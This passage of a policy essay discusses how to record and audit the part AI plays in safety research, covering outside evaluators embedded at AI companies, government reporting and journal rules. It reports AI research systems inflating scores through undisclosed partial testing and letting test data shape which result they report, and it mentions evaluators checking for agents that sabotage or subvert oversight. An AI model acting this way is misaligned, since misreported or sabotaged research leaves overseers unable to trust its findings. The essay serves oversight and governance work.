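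The objection is correct for some work. A proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or a model wrote the proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem means what they think it means, but they can do that by reading it. Some safety findings are nearly as easy to check. If an agent reports a prompt that makes a model reveal private data, anyone with access to the model can try the prompt.

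The opposite finding, that no such prompt exists or that a model is safe, is much harder to check. It depends on what the researchers tried, what they left out and how they chose which result to report, and a finished paper may show none of this. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues corrupted 30 percent of the test labels, so the best honest score was about 70 percent. A system called Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent after testing its method on only part of the data, which its paper didn't mention. In another experiment, an automated system had to choose which of five candidate methods to develop or report. The AI Scientist picked the method that did worst in training 49 percent of the time when that method had the best test score, and never when it had the worst. A reader who saw only the chosen method couldn't tell that the test data had helped to select it.

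Someone defending the objection could reply that reviewers should then ask for the code, data and logs, but still ignore who did the work. This is mostly right, because much of a record's value comes from the inputs, steps and checks it documents. These are as much a part of a study's merits as the final paper is, so reviewers should want them from people too.

But who or what produced a study matters for questions that no single study can answer. Reading one sound-looking study closely won't reveal whether five others share its blind spot, or which earlier results need another look when a model version turns out to be faulty. Overseers also can't examine every study on its merits, so they need a way to choose which ones to check. Origin is a reasonable basis for deciding where to look and how to combine findings, but not for accepting or rejecting any one of them. The deception study's result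 would be equally wrong whether a person or an agent had discarded the 60 conversations. But if an agent had done it, the company would also need to check every other study in which a copy of that agent had cleaned the data.

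## Who should keep the records, and who should see them?

AI companies should keep the detailed records of research done inside them, because their systems generate the logs and their staff need them to trace faults. But if nobody outside a company can read its records, it could overlook or hide a bad result without anyone else noticing. Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though none is specifically assigned to check what part AI played in safety research. Independent researchers have no company to keep these records for them, and the venues that publish their work mostly punish careless use of AI without recording what the AI did.

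### What companies volunteer

Companies choose what to publish about AI's part in their research, as Anthropic did with its automation index. OpenAI argues that developers should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Even without such a rule, OpenAI plans to keep publishing data as far as security and trade secrets allow.

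Requiring companies to publish totals would help, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the totals meant much. In the hypothetical deception study, the company could truthfully report that a researcher had approved every exclusion of data, even though that researcher never opened the 60 conversations. Someone independent would have to check the totals against the underlying records.

OpenAI appears less keen on mandatory third-party audits. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for such audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can consistently support public tracking and oppose audits, but it would then be assessing its own records.

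### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators therefore examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

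The amount that companies redact varies widely. In early 2026, METR studied the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the later assessment of its research pace, telling METR that it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

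This contrast suggests that outsiders may struggle to scrutinize provenance records, which describe the research process in even more detail. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced pilots with METR, the evaluation organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

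The evaluators could come across flawed research by AI systems, but each is looking for something else.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it might reveal about research done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, and earlier the speed of its research | How much staff use AI, and possibly how well they check it |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitors meant to catch it | Failures that existing tests and monitors missed |
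| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, tests or internal use | Sabotage by research agents |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Faulty evaluations, whoever wrote them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Little directly |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest, because its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models undermine oversight of themselves or their successors. That could expose deliberate sabotage, but it would be less likely to catch an agent that discarded 60 conversations by mistake, since that agent's behaviour wouldn't look like subversion.

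The terms would also make it hard to report on AI's research. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of those models did a faulty safety study, Transluce could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives its unredacted findings, but not the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a different restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If the only evidence that nobody opened the 60 conversations was a researcher's admission, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. A log showing that the file stayed closed would let the evaluators establish it themselves, although OpenAI could still ask them to redact the evidence.

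Access is also of little use without enough people to check the records. METR's team at Anthropic amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny, while Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once. If each agent added one entry a day to a research record and an evaluator needed ten minutes to check an entry, checking 1 percent of them would take 50 hours a day, or more than six full-time staff.

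### What governments could learn

Governments could demand information that companies won't publish. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. They suggest starting with AI use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert research, and how companies divide their computing power and research budgets.

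Combining figures protects secrets only if enough companies take part. If two companies report a total, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's. With four companies, each learns only the combined figure for its three rivals. But a combined figure hides which company has a problem, so incidents would need separate reports.

The think tank IFP wants more of this information to be public. It recommends that companies share data on the automation of their research and that Congress legislate on risk management, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It also proposes a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would need the expertise to interpret such reports. Whistleblower protection matters for provenance records because an employee may be the only person who knows that a required check never happened.

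As enacted, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require developers to record which parts of their safety research AI carried out. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. The RAISE Act is similar, but its amended version takes effect only in January 2027. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

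### Secrecy, privacy and security

A more radical proposal is to make everything public. The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a long assessment of AI companies, argues that full openness would make the rules for AI alignment far simpler to work out and enforce. At present, evaluators have to show in advance that each piece of information they want to publish is relevant to the risk. This is an obstacle because a detail such as a discarded file may look irrelevant until someone finds out what was in it.

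Publishing raw logs would carry serious risks. Rivals could learn how a company trains its models from a log of an agent repairing a training run, and a log from a security evaluation could contain a working attack. Even logs kept private would attract thieves. Companies could reduce these risks by storing logs separately from the short records that refer to them, and by letting evaluators read the logs only on company premises.

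Privacy is another problem. Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring of people is neither practical nor socially acceptable, but a provenance record has to include some of what people did, such as whether researcher B opened the 60 conversations. If managers used those entries to rank staff, researchers would learn to open files without reading them. Records shared outside the team could replace each person's name with a code, with the key available only to those investigating a fault.

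These conflicts are easier to manage if different people see different parts of the record. One workable division would be:

| Reader | What they would see | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's safety staff | All records and logs | Trace a fault and recheck the work it affected |
| Outside evaluators | All records, and logs for a sample they choose | Find false or missing entries |
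| Government | Serious incidents and AI's part in high-stakes decisions, in confidence | Compare companies and investigate |
| The public | AI's share of safety research, how much of it people checked, and which published results the company has withdrawn | Judge how far to trust the company's findings |

An evaluator or public body could also be the outside party that holds the latest hash of each company's records. This would reveal nothing about the research and cost very little. It would be worth doing even if companies and evaluators never agreed on what to publish.

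### Rules at journals and conferences

Conferences, journals and preprint servers are the obvious record keepers outside the companies. So far they have mostly tried to limit bad submissions. The preprint server arXiv temporarily bans authors who submit AI output they haven't checked. The computational linguistics association ACL and the NeurIPS position-paper track reject papers without review for breaches such as invented references or forbidden AI writing.

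Invented references are becoming more common. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), found one invented reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Rejecting papers for this is fair, because an invented reference is a fault whether a person or an AI wrote it, and an editor can confirm it. But a paper whose references are all real can still fail to disclose 60 conversations with an AI system.

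The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) instead limits how many papers each researcher can submit, a rule it introduced after its single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year. Each submission uses part of every author's annual quota, and it uses less when there are more authors. A researcher can submit two single-author papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. Active reviewers and editors get twice the quota.

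The quota applies whether or not anyone used AI, so it gives authors no new reason to hide AI use. However, it could encourage people to add co-authors who contributed nothing, and it most restricts researchers who work alone. A careful independent researcher with three good results would have to hold one back or submit it elsewhere.

The organisers of the interpretability workshop favour publishing all authors' names, including those on rejected papers, once anonymous review is over. People might then take more care over what they submit. When the organisers asked people with heavily flagged abstracts for permission to show the abstracts as examples, almost all refused, which suggests that exposure matters to them. But ICLR already names authors on rejected and withdrawn papers, and it still receives many papers that are largely AI-written. Naming people could also discourage newcomers from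 submitting honest work that might fail.

### The cost of admitting AI use

None of these rules will produce good records if authors suffer for disclosing AI help. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learned that AI had helped. That difference could easily matter for a borderline paper. They also report that only 1.5 percent of medical manuscripts disclose such help.

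The ratings measured perceived quality, so they can't show whether the papers were worse. Some suspicion may be reasonable, since heavily AI-written papers did badly at the interpretability workshop. But authors who hide their AI use avoid that suspicion, so the penalty falls only on those who disclose it.

Suppose disclosure lowers a paper's chance of acceptance from 30 to 25 percent, and editors catch 2 percent of the authors who conceal their AI use. Authors then benefit from concealment unless the penalty for getting caught outweighs the benefit of 2.5 acceptances (0.05 / 0.02). A venue could punish concealment more harshly, but this would hurt innocent authors when the evidence is weak. Banning AI use is not enough either, as ICML found with its reviewers.

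Castellacci and colleagues conclude that disclosure should be mandatory, standardised and verifiable, because it disadvantages the author while everyone else benefits. That would work better than the current voluntary statements, because submitting a record would no longer single anyone out if every author had to do it. Venues could reduce the remaining penalty by having reviewers score the paper before they see who or what did each part. Reviewers would still need the methods, data and checks from the start, since these affect whether the result is right.

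### Separate venues

Some researchers would go further and give AI-assisted safety research its own venues. Authors there could be open about what AI did, and reviewers elsewhere would have fewer such papers to read. The organisers could require full provenance records and learn which kinds of AI work tend to fail. Agents4Science has already shown that authors will supply at least rough ratings.

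It would be difficult to decide which papers belong in a separate venue. AI wrote most of the code for the deception study, but humans made most of the decisions, so it could reasonably be included or excluded. If almost every safety paper soon has a similar mixture, the venue would either take nearly the whole field or need an arbitrary cut-off.

A separate venue might also attract mainly weak papers. An author with a strong AI-assisted result could hide the AI's part and submit to a better-known conference, leaving the venue with work that others had rejected. Readers would then have good reason to distrust it, and authors would have even more reason to hide their AI use. If AI systems also did most of the reviewing there, they could miss the same errors as the AI systems that helped write the papers.

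The argument that reviewers should judge work on its merits also counts against a separate venue. In a version discussed by Castellacci and colleagues, computer help counts as cheating in chess because the game tests unaided thinking, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. They accept this only in part, because nobody can verify how an insight arose if its origin can't be reconstructed. They also point out that universities use papers to predict what researchers will do next, which is hard without knowing their own contribution.

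Both those objections support keeping records, but neither requires a separate venue. A temporary track within an existing conference seems better. It could accept papers with any amount of AI involvement, require complete records and apply the conference's usual standards. If the records proved useful, the conference could extend the requirement to every paper.

### Researchers without a company's logs

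A public repository that accepts provenance records from anyone would serve independent researchers best. A preprint server or nonprofit could run it. A single conference would be a poor host because many safety results appear as forum posts and are never submitted to a conference.

The researcher would use an open-source tool to record the work and send the repository a hash of the record at regular intervals. The hash wouldn't reveal the idea, so nobody could steal it. On publication, the researcher would deposit the full record, and reviewers or readers could check it against the earlier hashes. Dangerous material, such as a working jailbreak, could stay in a restricted part of the repository.

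Those hashes would prove only that the record existed by a certain date. A researcher could still have left things out or invented them. Most users of leading models reach them through a company's service, and that company could offer researchers a signed copy of each session to deposit. This would give researchers evidence similar to what an AI company can get from its own systems, without having to build anything.

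Signed sessions wouldn't cover models that researchers run on their own computers. Reviewers would have to check that work by rerunning the important steps. This is often easier than for a company's research, because independent projects tend to be smaller and use models anyone can download. The repository should still accept records of this work and mark them as unconfirmed. Rejecting them would push researchers towards the companies' models, including those whose research is meant to test the companies' claims.
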